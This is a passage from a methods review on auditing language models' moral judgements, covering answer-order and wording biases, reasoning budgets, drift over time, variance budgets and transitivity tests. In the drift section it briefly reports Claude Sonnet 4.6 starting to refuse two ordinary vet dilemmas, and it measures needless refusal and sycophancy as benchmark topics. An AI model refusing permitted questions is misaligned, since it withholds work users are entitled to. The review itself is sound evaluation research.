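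The labels are much more reliable when the five categories are reduced to whether the reply blames the narrator at all. On that question, the two people agreed 88.7% of the time, and the kappa between the labelling model and each person was 0.79 to 0.90. The evidence for a shift away from blaming the narrator is therefore stronger than the evidence for shifts between specific verdicts.

Huang had far less trouble with free text. One prompt required the model to decide and to state a single course of action in its own words, without using "yes", "no" or a letter. Two judge models from different companies both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. This was an easier task, with two courses of action instead of five degrees of blame, but the results show that free text can be labelled reliably when the prompt requires a decision.

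### Short answers and long ones

Before these experiments, Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models answer value-laden political questions differently in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Researchers later asked whether the length of the reply also affects their answers.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long replies from five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The short task used the 1,360 conflicts in DailyDilemmas, each a choice between two actions that stand for several values. For example, disclosing an illness may express honesty and courage, while keeping it secret may express privacy. The model picked an action in each conflict. From these choices, an algorithm designed to rank players in team games calculated how strongly the model favoured each of 301 values.

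For the long task, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemmas, starting with those that reflected its most important values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and the earlier a value appeared on average, the higher it ranked. The rankings from short and long replies correlated only weakly. The 10- and 20-argument rankings matched each other better than either matched the 5-argument rankings.

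Length is only one of several differences between these tasks. One ranking comes from decisions and the other from the order of arguments, and each needs its own method of calculation. Random error also weakens any correlation. If *R* is the correlation between two runs of the same measure, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{short}} \times R_{\text{long}}}$$

If rerunning the short task gives a correlation of 0.6 with the first run, and rerunning the long task gives 0.5, the observed correlation between the two tasks would be only about 0.55 even if the model had exactly the same values in both. Nair and Wang compared repeated long replies and found that those from one model, OLMo 7B, were inconsistent with each other. They suggest that this may explain the model's weak correlation between short and long replies. A simpler way to test the effect of length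 would be to record which action each reply recommends and count how often the long reply reverses the short one.

### Stated values and choices in context

A model may also say it values one thing and then choose another in a concrete case. Researchers call this the gap between stated and revealed preferences, although in most of these tests the "revealed" choice is only an answer about a hypothetical situation.

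Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap between stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice, in 24 models. For the stated ranking, they asked each model which of two values it put first. For the revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas and counted each choice as a win for some values and a loss for others, as in a chess rating. They compared the two rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relationship.

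In the usual version of this test, the model has to pick a side in both tasks, and the correlations varied widely between models. When the researchers also allowed "equal preference" and "depends" in the stated task, the correlations rose, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they allowed those answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models.

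Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the last result doesn't mean that the models contradicted themselves more. In the stated task, between 48% and 100% of a model's answers were neutral. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 48% of them, 62 comparisons remain. If it is neutral on 95%, only six remain, and it takes at least 15 to put 16 values in a single order. The researchers say that the correlation becomes unreliable at this point.

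A neutral answer can also be the right one. Someone who says that the priority between honesty and privacy depends on the case, and then favours privacy in one case and honesty in another, is consistent. Forcing them to rank the two values in advance would create a contradiction with one of those judgements.

The protocol also affected whether more capable models had a smaller gap. When "depends" was allowed only in the stated task, they did (a rank correlation of 0.58 between capability and agreement, p = 0.02). With forced answers in both tasks, the correlation was slightly negative and not significant. The positive result comes from 16 models and would narrowly miss significance after a simple correction for the three such tests.

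Instructions did not reliably bring models' choices closer to their stated rankings. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas, its choices often moved further from that ranking, and this happened consistently with the Claude models.

### When software changes the question

A user may never see the prompt that reaches the model, because developers often wrap models in a scaffold, software that adds tools, a second opinion or a way of dividing up the work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and through three scaffolds, scoring 60,112 answers on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal. The same question about protocols applies to these benchmarks, although they don't test moral dilemmas.

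Two scaffolds, one with simple tools and one with a critic, each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. It split each question into parts and sent them to separate copies of the model. The split usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so most copies were answering an open question. A final step then received the original question with its options and turned the partial answers into a choice.

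This led Gringras to test the form of the answer separately. Five models answered the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form, both directly and through a scaffold that passed on the whole question. Each of the four conditions had 1,100 answers:

| | Direct | Scaffold with the whole question |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 772 safe or correct | 772 |
| Open-ended | 843 | 837 |

The scaffold made almost no difference, while the open-ended format raised the overall score by about 6 percentage points. It raised scores by 19.6 points for sycophancy and 4.8 points for bias, but lowered them by 9.2 points on a test of general knowledge.

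As with the Reddit dilemmas, the scoring changed along with the form of the reply. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so Gringras treats the gap as a property of the whole measurement, not as evidence that open questions make models safer. On sycophancy, an open reply can also set out both sides without agreeing with the user, which fixed answers may not allow. Detecting refusals by keywords instead of with a judge model would have created, reversed or overstated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings.

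### Reasoning as a setting

Developers can ask many models for more or less reasoning. The evidence supports treating reasoning as one more part of the protocol, rather than treating the answer produced with the most reasoning as the model's considered view. The earlier results on added cues also support this, because reasoning weakened the effects of some cues and strengthened those of others.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four reasoning models on their 1,200 texts and found an overall flip rate of 19.4%, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. They compare this with flip rates of 22% to 28% between structured protocols and conclude that deliberation does not remove the instability. The comparison is hard to assess. They also break down the reasoning models' flip rates by type of edit to the story, so the two sets of figures may measure different kinds of flip.

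The researchers also looked for signs in the written reasoning that a model had checked itself, such as reconsidering a first impression. When a model checked itself under all three protocols, its verdict stayed the same in only 37.9% of scenarios, compared with 76.2% when it never did. But when one model checked itself on a scenario, the others did so 85.2% of the time. Models therefore probably check themselves more on harder dilemmas, and the difference doesn't show that checking makes verdicts less stable.

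Huang measured how much reasoning the models actually did, which often had little to do with the request:

| Model | Requested reasoning | Median tokens used | Replies with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | up to 8,000 tokens | 639 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | up to 8,000 tokens | 476 | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | up to 8,000 tokens | 7 | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low effort | 0 | 96.5% |
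| Claude Sonnet 5 | low effort | 0 | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | low effort | 0 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | high effort | 65 | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | maximum effort | 191 | 15.8% |

Where the models did reason, the largest biases shrank. With "yes" printed first, the bias towards "no" fell from 0.91 to 0.22 in Sonnet 4.5, from 0.74 to 0.42 in Haiku 4.5 and from 0.32 to 0.04 in Opus 5. Other biases remained. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 nearly lost its preference for the last option (from 0.13 to 0.02) but kept its preference for the word "no" (from 0.15 to 0.16). The maximum-effort tests were run about two weeks after the others, so some of that change could be due to the date. In GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning created a bias towards "yes", which rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort.

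GPT-5.6-Luna shows why the amount of reasoning used matters. Its small bias on yes-or-no questions stayed the same at every effort level, but this doesn't show that reasoning made no difference, because even at high effort it gave 62% of those answers without any reasoning. On the questions with "A" and "B" as labels, it skipped reasoning only 20.5% of the time, and its preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22. That preference depends on the "approve" and "oppose" wording, so the improvement may not carry over to other questions.

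The average bias can also shrink while the bias on the closest dilemmas stays about the same. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced the average effect of the word "no" from 0.40 to 0.28. But Huang's fitted curves imply that on a perfectly balanced dilemma, the effect was about 0.50 without reasoning and 0.54 with it. Reasoning made the model more decisive, so fewer dilemmas were close enough for the word to matter. The 0.54 estimate is less certain, because about half of the fitted rates with reasoning were at or near 0% or 100%.

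### Comparing models under different protocols

Giving every model the same protocol doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because models respond to a protocol differently. In this invented example, the numbers are the share of stories in which each model blames the narrator:

| | Verdict requested | Free advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 30% | 20% |

Model A is 10 points harsher than the other model under one protocol and 10 points more lenient under the other. Both models average 25% across the two protocols, so the average doesn't show this difference. No single correction for the protocol would work, because switching protocols changes one model's result by 30 points and the other's by 10.

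Gringras found that GPT-5.2 scored best on the sycophancy items in multiple-choice form, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored best in open-ended form. The scaffold that split up questions lowered Opus 4.6's score on that benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Researchers who claim that one model is less sycophantic than another therefore have to name the protocol, unless they have tried several and found the same order each time.

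Researchers who have time for only one protocol should choose one that resembles the intended use. Forced verdicts suit a model that will approve or reject content, and free replies suit one that will advise people about their relationships. Researchers should also report the number of reasoning tokens used as well as the reasoning setting. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Haiku 4.5 used a median of 639 and Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 7, so a comparison of the two "with reasoning" would mostly compare a model that reasoned with one that did not.

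## Repeat runs, drift and combining many prompts

A model's answers can vary from run to run and from week to week even when the scenario, question and protocol are fixed. Measuring either kind of variation requires sending the same prompt many times.

### Measuring chance with repeat runs

Self-agreement is the share of scenarios on which several identical runs all give the same verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used three such runs to measure their noise floor. All three runs agreed on 96.1% of dilemmas for GPT-4.1 and 86.6% for DeepSeek V3.

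Three runs miss a lot of uncertainty. A model that gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will still be unanimous in 73% of such tests. For a finer measure, they sampled 15 replies to each of 200 dilemmas and calculated the normalised entropy:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here *K* is the number of possible verdicts (five in this study) and *p*ₖ is the share of replies that gave verdict *k*. A verdict that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 when every reply gives the same verdict and 1 when all five verdicts are equally common.

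| How 15 replies split | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0 |
| 14 and 1 | 0.15 |
| 12 and 3 | 0.31 |
| 8 and 7 | 0.43 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3 | 1 |

The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's average is about what a model would score if, on every dilemma, one reply in 15 differed from the rest.

These figures apply to a temperature of 0.4, and a lower setting would reduce them. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a temperature of zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. Low entropy also doesn't rule out a format bias, since a model that always picks the first option has an entropy of 0.

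### Why uncertain verdicts flip more often

Entropy on the unedited story predicted how often a verdict would flip when the story was edited. To avoid using the same run in both measures, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against the verdict from run 1. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower range is safer because it comes from this split.

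In their fitted curves, the chance of a flip rose from 15% to 25% on dilemmas with an entropy near 0.05 to between 35% and 55% on those at 0.4. They conclude that edits tip ambiguous cases one way or the other.

Chance could explain most of the flips on the uncertain dilemmas. If the model is split between two verdicts, an entropy of 0.4 means a split of about 65 to 35, and two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 45% of the time. At an entropy of 0.05, they would disagree only about 3% of the time, so most of the flips there need another explanation. Entropy is a good guide to which single verdicts to distrust, but the correlation doesn't show that edits have more influence on uncertain dilemmas.

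### The same model on a different day

Repeat runs on one afternoon can't reveal drift, a change in a model's behaviour over time. On 5 March 2026, Himmelreich sent the original trolley prompt to GPT-4o 1,000 times, and 30.3% of the replies were "yes". Nine days later, he sent the same prompt to the same dated version of the model 100 times, and 14% were "yes". The rates were stable within each session, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 9 points between samples of these sizes.

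Most of the change was in how often GPT-4o gave a clear answer. Replies without one rose from 49% to 69%. Among the clear answers, the share of "yes" fell from 59% to 45%, but the 45% comes from only 31 replies, so the model's leaning may not have changed. This pattern fits Himmelreich's suggestion that OpenAI had altered its safety filters, which operate outside the model, though other changes to the servers could have had the same effect.

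Drift can easily look like an effect of wording. On 14 March, the original prompt and the version that asked for "No or Yes" both got 14% "yes", so reversing the order of the answers made no difference that day. If Himmelreich had compared the reversed version with the original prompt's result from 5 March, reversing the order would have seemed to halve the rate.

Huang found drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 between June and August 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights and configuration behind a model name do not change, but the software that routes requests, screens them and samples the replies can, which causes "minor differences". With reasoning off, the measured effect of printed order on the answers fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091. The yes–no bias measured in the same trials was −0.273 in both months, so an auditor who tracked only that bias would have missed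 the change. The size of the fall in the order effect is uncertain because the estimate comes from 11 matched groups of prompts, but in two larger comparisons it fell by 41% and 48%.

Other behaviour changed more abruptly. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. It also began refusing to answer the two dilemmas about a vet.

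A model can change many individual answers between runs without drifting. Huang sent identical prompts to three models again days to weeks later. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time, but GPT-5.6-Luna did so only 85.6% of the time. Luna's average stance moved by only 0.001, so most of its changed answers cancelled out, as random variation does.

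### What to record

A researcher can't go back and measure last month's model, so the records have to be complete at the time. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends recording exact model versions, settings and prompts word for word. Together with the advice from Himmelreich and Huang, that gives a list like this:

- the full model identifier, and the date and time of every request
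- any code the provider returns to identify its server set-up, such as OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, which Himmelreich did not save
- the temperature, other sampling settings, token limits and rules for retrying
- the reasoning level requested and the reasoning tokens used
- the complete text sent to the model
- every raw reply, including refusals and unreadable ones

The complete text sent to the model may be much longer than the researcher's prompt. Huang intercepted the requests sent by command-line programs that developers use to run models. By default, Anthropic's program added a system prompt of 17,766 characters about software engineering, and OpenAI's added one of 21,335. Even at its minimum setting, Anthropic's program added about 500 characters. Sending requests directly to the provider's programming interface avoids these additions.

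Researchers should also interleave the prompt variants instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that drift affects all of them equally. Huang collected the data one question form at a time and therefore could not check most configurations for drift. Before combining data from different months, a researcher can resend some of the old prompts and compare the answers.

### Why more runs cannot replace more prompts

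Suppose a researcher wants a model's average choice rate over all reasonable wordings of a dilemma, and tests *P* wordings chosen at random with *R* runs each. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{P \times R}$$

where $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of the choice rate between wordings and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of single answers to one wording. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

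Take $\sigma_P = 0.15$ and $\sigma_R = 0.5$, which is the spread of single answers when each option is equally likely. The standard error, the typical size of the error, is the square root of the variance:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

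Running 20 wordings 50 times each, instead of one wording 1,000 times, reduces the 95% margin of error from about 30 percentage points either way to about 7 for the same number of requests.

Under this formula, adding prompts is always better than adding runs when the number of requests is fixed. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for a different statistic, assuming that adding prompts takes no extra work. In a moral audit it does, because someone has to check that each wording poses the same decision. Some repeat runs are also needed to estimate the noise floor. Answer order and labels don't need random sampling, since counterbalancing cancels their average effect directly.

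Ignoring the variation between wordings makes the stated confidence less accurate as the number of runs grows. With the numbers above and a single wording, a nominal 95% interval based only on the runs would contain the true average in about 46% of studies with 100 runs, 16% with 1,000 and 5% with 10,000. In Messing's tests on safety ratings and political texts, standard errors calculated the usual way were 53% to 70% too small.

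### Scenarios, not calls, are the unit of inference

Most claims about a model's morals go beyond the dilemmas in the test. The uncertainty then depends on how much the answers vary between dilemmas. If *S* dilemmas each appear in the same *P* wordings with *R* runs, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{SP}^2}{S P} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{S P R}$$

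Here $\sigma_S$ is the spread between dilemmas. The effect of wording now has two parts, $\sigma_P$ for shifts that are the same in every dilemma and $\sigma_{SP}$ for shifts that differ between dilemmas.

As an invented example, suppose these are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.14, and $\sigma_R$ is still 0.5. Eighteen dilemmas in ten wordings with ten runs each take 1,800 requests and give a standard error of 0.074. Increasing the runs a hundredfold, to 180,000 requests, reduces the standard error only to 0.073. Using 180 dilemmas with one run of each wording also takes 1,800 requests, but gives a standard error of 0.030. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) proves a similar result for comparisons on benchmarks, where more repeats reduce only the noise from individual calls.

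This is why Huang calculated the intervals by resampling dilemmas rather than trials, using a method called the bootstrap. A program draws 18 dilemmas at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. All the trials for a dilemma stay together in each draw, so extra trials can't make the interval artificially narrow.

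Dilemmas from one template, such as versions of the trolley problem, should also stay together if the claim is about dilemmas in general. If the claim is about one particular dilemma, variation between dilemmas doesn't matter, and more wordings are the best use of the budget.

### Finding the largest source of error

The formulas need estimates of each kind of variation, which researchers can get using generalisability theory, developed by psychologists for tests marked by human raters. The researcher runs every combination of conditions in a small pilot study and splits the total variance into parts for scenarios, wordings, runs and their interactions. The researcher can then use these parts to predict how precise any larger design would be.

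Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated data. Three models rate 120 written requests by language learners for how appropriate they are, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each. The usual check compares repeated runs of one model with one prompt, and gives a median reliability of 0.93 out of 1. The generalisability coefficient instead asks how well one rating would hold up with another acceptable prompt or model:

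$$G = \frac{\text{variance between requests}}{\text{variance between requests} + \text{variance from error}} = \frac{1.089}{1.089 + 0.386} = 0.74$$

The error consists of 0.154 from models ranking the requests differently, 0.052 from the ranking changing with the prompt, 0.072 from combinations of model and prompt, and 0.108 from differences between runs. Repeat runs can reveal only the differences between runs. Five runs of one configuration would raise *G* to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models would raise it to 0.88.

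A moral audit usually studies one model at a time, so the wordings and runs are the sources of error and the dilemmas take the place of the requests. One coefficient measures how well a single randomly chosen form of the question preserves a model's ordering of the dilemmas. In Huang's ratings it ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. By the standard formula, averaging four forms would raise 0.79 to about 0.94. The coefficient reflects only the order of the dilemmas, so wording could still shift all the ratings up or down together.

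The choice of judge can matter more than the wording of the prompt. Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a benchmark in which judge models decide whether replies are safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Wording accounted for less than 0.5% overall, but its effect varied between judges, which added 12.4%. Compared with one prompt and one judge, using three of each would cut the standard error by 49% and require nine times as many judgements. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would require 120 times as many and cut the error by only another 5%.

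On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, all wording effects combined accounted for 2.7% of the variance, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%. Factual questions have right answers that a capable model will give under most wordings, so this result probably doesn't carry over to dilemmas. Still, it is a reason to run a pilot before paying for dozens of prompt variants.

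### Plotting the result under every prompt

A specification curve shows the separate results that an average combines. The researcher lists every defensible combination of design choices, calculates the result for each, and plots the results from lowest to highest. A grid underneath shows which choices produced each point. If 24 versions of a dilemma give choice rates between 70% and 80%, the curve is nearly flat and the average is a fair summary. If 12 versions give about 20% and the other 12 about 90%, the average of 55% describes none of them, and the grid may show that one design choice, such as the order of the options, separates the two groups.

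Sometimes no single choice fully explains why results differ. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed the same survey data on immigration and welfare in 4,392 ways. Some analyses gave a positive effect and others a negative one, but none of the seven kinds of choice fully separated the two groups.

Crainic, Yee and Koh applied specification curves to simulated survey answers in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*. They varied the model, the description of the simulated person, the question's framing, the style of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples. Their 2,592 combinations covered six models and three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. The expected difference between political parties appeared on every question, and its direction was the same in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases.

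The choice of model mattered most on two of the three questions, but on gun control the framing of the question mattered more. There, framing explained 16% of the variance, the model explained 6.5%, and none of the other four choices explained more than the model did. The individual effects of the six choices therefore add up to less than half the variance on gun control, and the rest must come from combinations of choices or from chance. Testing one change at a time would miss the combinations.

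The direction of the gap between parties was also more trustworthy than its size. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues consider well posed, the simulated gap was about 1.7 to 2.2 times the real one, so a result that holds under almost every prompt can still be badly wrong.

Schwager, Hau and colleagues asked in *The Unsampled Truth* (June 2026) whether prompts affect answers more than the thing a test is meant to measure. They gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models playing five different people. For each person and question, they combined five equivalent versions each of the person's description, the instructions, the question and the answer symbols, making 625 prompts. On the main questionnaire, answers to two equivalent prompts typically differed by half a point to a full point on a five-point scale. Changing the instructions or answer symbols usually had more effect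 than rewording the question or the description.

They then compared the variation explained by these four components with the variation explained by who the model was playing:

$$\text{artefact share} = \frac{\text{variation explained by wording, instructions and symbols}}{\text{that variation} + \text{variation explained by the person}}$$

Many questions had a share above 50%, some even in the largest models (14 billion parameters). The share depends on how different the five people are. If wording explains 30% of the variation and the person explains 20%, the share is 60%. Five people with more contrasting personalities might raise the 20% to 45%, which would lower the share to 40%. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may contain too little about personality. The result is a reason for caution when using small models with these questionnaires, but it is weak evidence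 about the size of the problem in current large models.

### Shared biases and chosen prompts

Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between prompts. Kishore built a bias towards longer texts into every simulated model rating. The average over four prompts and three models had a generalisability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings, and neither figure revealed the bias. The bias even made the ratings look more reliable, because they were too high for the same long texts across all models and prompts. Kishore detected it by checking whether the gap between model and human ratings grew with length. Himmelreich found that the phrase "Should I" triggered refusals, and averaging over twenty wordings that all begin with this phrase would not remove that effect. A researcher has to suspect a shared bias and vary its cause to find it.

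The variance formula also assumes that the wordings are a random sample of reasonable ones, but no list of reasonable wordings exists. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) notes that comparing prompts can only find the best of a limited set that reflects the researcher's intuitions. A model will look stable across twenty near-copies of one sentence and erratic across versions that change the decision. The share of a specification curve that supports a conclusion has the same weakness, because adding five more versions of a favourable wording raises that share.

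Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. Fewer paraphrases give a poor estimate of how much wording matters. With four prompts, the estimated variance between prompts was 0.053, but its 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996.

### Many comparisons and false positives

The more prompts, models and scenario features an audit tests, the more likely it is to find a bias that doesn't exist. If a model has no real biases and an audit runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test would need a p-value below 0.0025. This makes small but real effects harder to detect, so researchers should decide beforehand which few comparisons matter most.

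A correction works only if the researcher counts every test, including abandoned ones. Vaccaro used 2,430 set-ups to test language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Some of this spread may be legitimate, because the set-ups varied the question and how far the number was from the answer. But a researcher could create what Vaccaro calls an "illusion of robustness" by selecting one prompt and three models that showed anchoring with it, then reporting that the effect held across model families.

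Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, prompts and analysis before collecting the data. In studies of people, the cost of recruiting participants limits how much researchers can try in advance, but with a model they can test fifteen prompts in an afternoon and then register the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, though readers have to trust the answer. A stronger safeguard is to develop the prompts on one set of dilemmas and test the conclusion on another, with new wordings written by someone else.

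## Whether a consistent answer reflects a judgement

A model can give the same answer across every rerun and prompt variant without judging the dilemma. In psychology, a measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was highly reliable in Huang's tests, almost always repeating its answer to an identical prompt. But when it answered without reasoning, it nearly always said "no", even when the question was reversed, so its yes-or-no answers had almost no validity as a measure of its view.

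One way to test validity is to look for convergent evidence, meaning agreement between measures that don't share the same faults. Suppose a model tends to favour whichever option the story describes at greater length. Two questionnaires built on the same stories would then agree partly because of that habit. If *V*ₜ is the variance due to the model's leaning, *V*f the variance due to the fault and *V*ₑ the variance due to chance, the correlation between two such measures is

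$$r_{\text{shared fault}} = \frac{V_T + V_F}{V_T + V_F + V_E} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{separate faults}} = \frac{V_T}{V_T + V_F + V_E}$$

With variances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the correlation is 0.8 if the measures share the fault and 0.2 if each has its own unrelated fault.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang's free-text check rules out the answer format as a shared fault. The models stated their decisions in their own words, and judge models from two companies transcribed them with 99.3% agreement.

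The judges never recorded opposite decisions. All 159 of their disagreements were about whether the reply contained a decision. Reversing the order of the judge's options (2,257 comparisons) or giving the judge neutral labels (1,123 comparisons) never reversed a recorded decision either.

Huang then compared the decisions with the models' graded ratings of the same dilemmas and found a median correlation of 0.87 across 21 configurations. The median correlation was also 0.87 between the decisions and the stance calculated from balanced yes-or-no questions. A preference for the word "no" can't affect a numerical rating, and a preference for high numbers can't affect a free-text decision, so the agreement is good evidence of a leaning that the answer format did not create.

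The 99.3% figure is evidence only about how the replies were labelled. Two judges can agree on what a reply says whether or not it reflects a judgement. The labels were also less certain when replies were vague. Huang labelled 120 deliberately difficult replies without seeing the judges' labels, and agreed with one judge in only 88% of cases and the other in only 78% on whether the reply contained a decision.

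The correlation of 0.87 also does not rule out a constant shift between measures. If a model's ratings put three dilemmas at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and its free-text decisions put them at 0, 0.5 and 1, the correlation is 1 even though the free-text decisions are more favourable to the cost–benefit course every time. All the measures used the same stories, so they share any fault in how a story is written, and the models may have seen many of the dilemmas in training. Huang accepts that coherent answers do not establish moral competence, which means reaching a verdict because of the considerations that matter morally.

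### Why a ranking should not run in a circle

If a model weighs how wrong different acts are, its choices should fit a ranking. Suppose it judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. No scores for wrongness could produce those choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. Preferences without such circles are called transitive. Economists also object to circular preferences on practical grounds, because someone who held them would pay a little to exchange each option for a preferred one, and end up with the original option and less money.

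Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models with reasoning off: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each prompt showed one-sentence descriptions of two acts and asked which was morally worse, "1" or "2". The researchers used six sets of acts, ranging from more to less serious. Each set had seven acts, one for each of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, which made 21 pairs. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

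Instead of sampling replies, they read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly from the model. They then applied three standards:

- **Single ranking:** the more probable choice in every pair fits one ranking. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
- **Confident ranking:** every choice fits one ranking with a probability of at least 90%. Eight passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- **Mixture of rankings:** the model could be drawing a ranking at random each time and following it. Thirteen passed. A model fails if, for example, it always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but judges A worse than C only half the time.

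The 60% pass rate on the single ranking is far above the 0.24% expected if a coin decided every pair. The test is also strict, because one circle among the 35 possible groups of three acts fails the set. The published results list circles in 39 of 2,100 groups, or 1.9%, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

### How a fixed answer bias affects the test

A bias towards one position can make a model's answers circular even when its underlying ranking is consistent. Suppose a model ranks X as worse than Y and Y as worse than Z, with a gap of 1 in log-odds between neighbours, and has a bias of 1.5 towards whichever act comes first. The table shows how often it picks the act it ranks as worse.

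| Pair | One printing | Reversed printing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 38% (Y first) | 92% (X first) | 65% |
| Y or Z | 38% (Z first) | 92% (Y first) | 65% |
| X or Z | 97% (X first) | 62% (Z first) | 80% |

In the first column, the model usually picks Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z, so its choices form a cycle. Averaging over both printings recovers the true ranking.

A bias can also produce a false pass. If the seven acts always appear in the same order, a model that always answers "1" will produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing the order will reverse that ranking. Averaging the two gives 50% for every pair, and this seven-way tie also passes.

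Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order changed the ranking, or the list of circles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. That count does not distinguish one swapped pair from a complete reversal. The published rankings include 14 comparisons in which both orders produced a ranking. In the nine from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, the two rankings disagreed on at most three of the 21 pairs, while in those from Gemini, Grok and Llama they disagreed on 17 to 20.

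A pair changes sides in this way only if the model gives the same number both times. The simplest reading is that those three models were responding to the numbers rather than the acts, but the same pattern would appear if the analysis had matched the numbers to the wrong acts in the reversed condition. In the original order, Grok's ranking differs from GPT-5.2's on only one pair in each of the two sets, which is surprising if Grok was ignoring the acts. The researchers published the raw probabilities, so others can check.

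When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models shared the same ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. They call this an artefact of averaging and report that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking of the fourth set in both orders. They also averaged over both printed order, which removes a bias, as in the table above, and different acts, which can hide real differences between them. Averaging only the two orders within each set would show how much of the instability comes from position.

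Even if the models rank the principles consistently, they may only be agreeing about how bad the particular acts are. In the fourth set, the violation of physical care is a woman swerving to run over a squirrel, and the violation of loyalty is a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for a rival team. People had rated running over the squirrel as much worse.

### The claim that models have coherent preferences

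A well-known study reached a much more favourable conclusion about models' consistency. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The prompt asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their formula, the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

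$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

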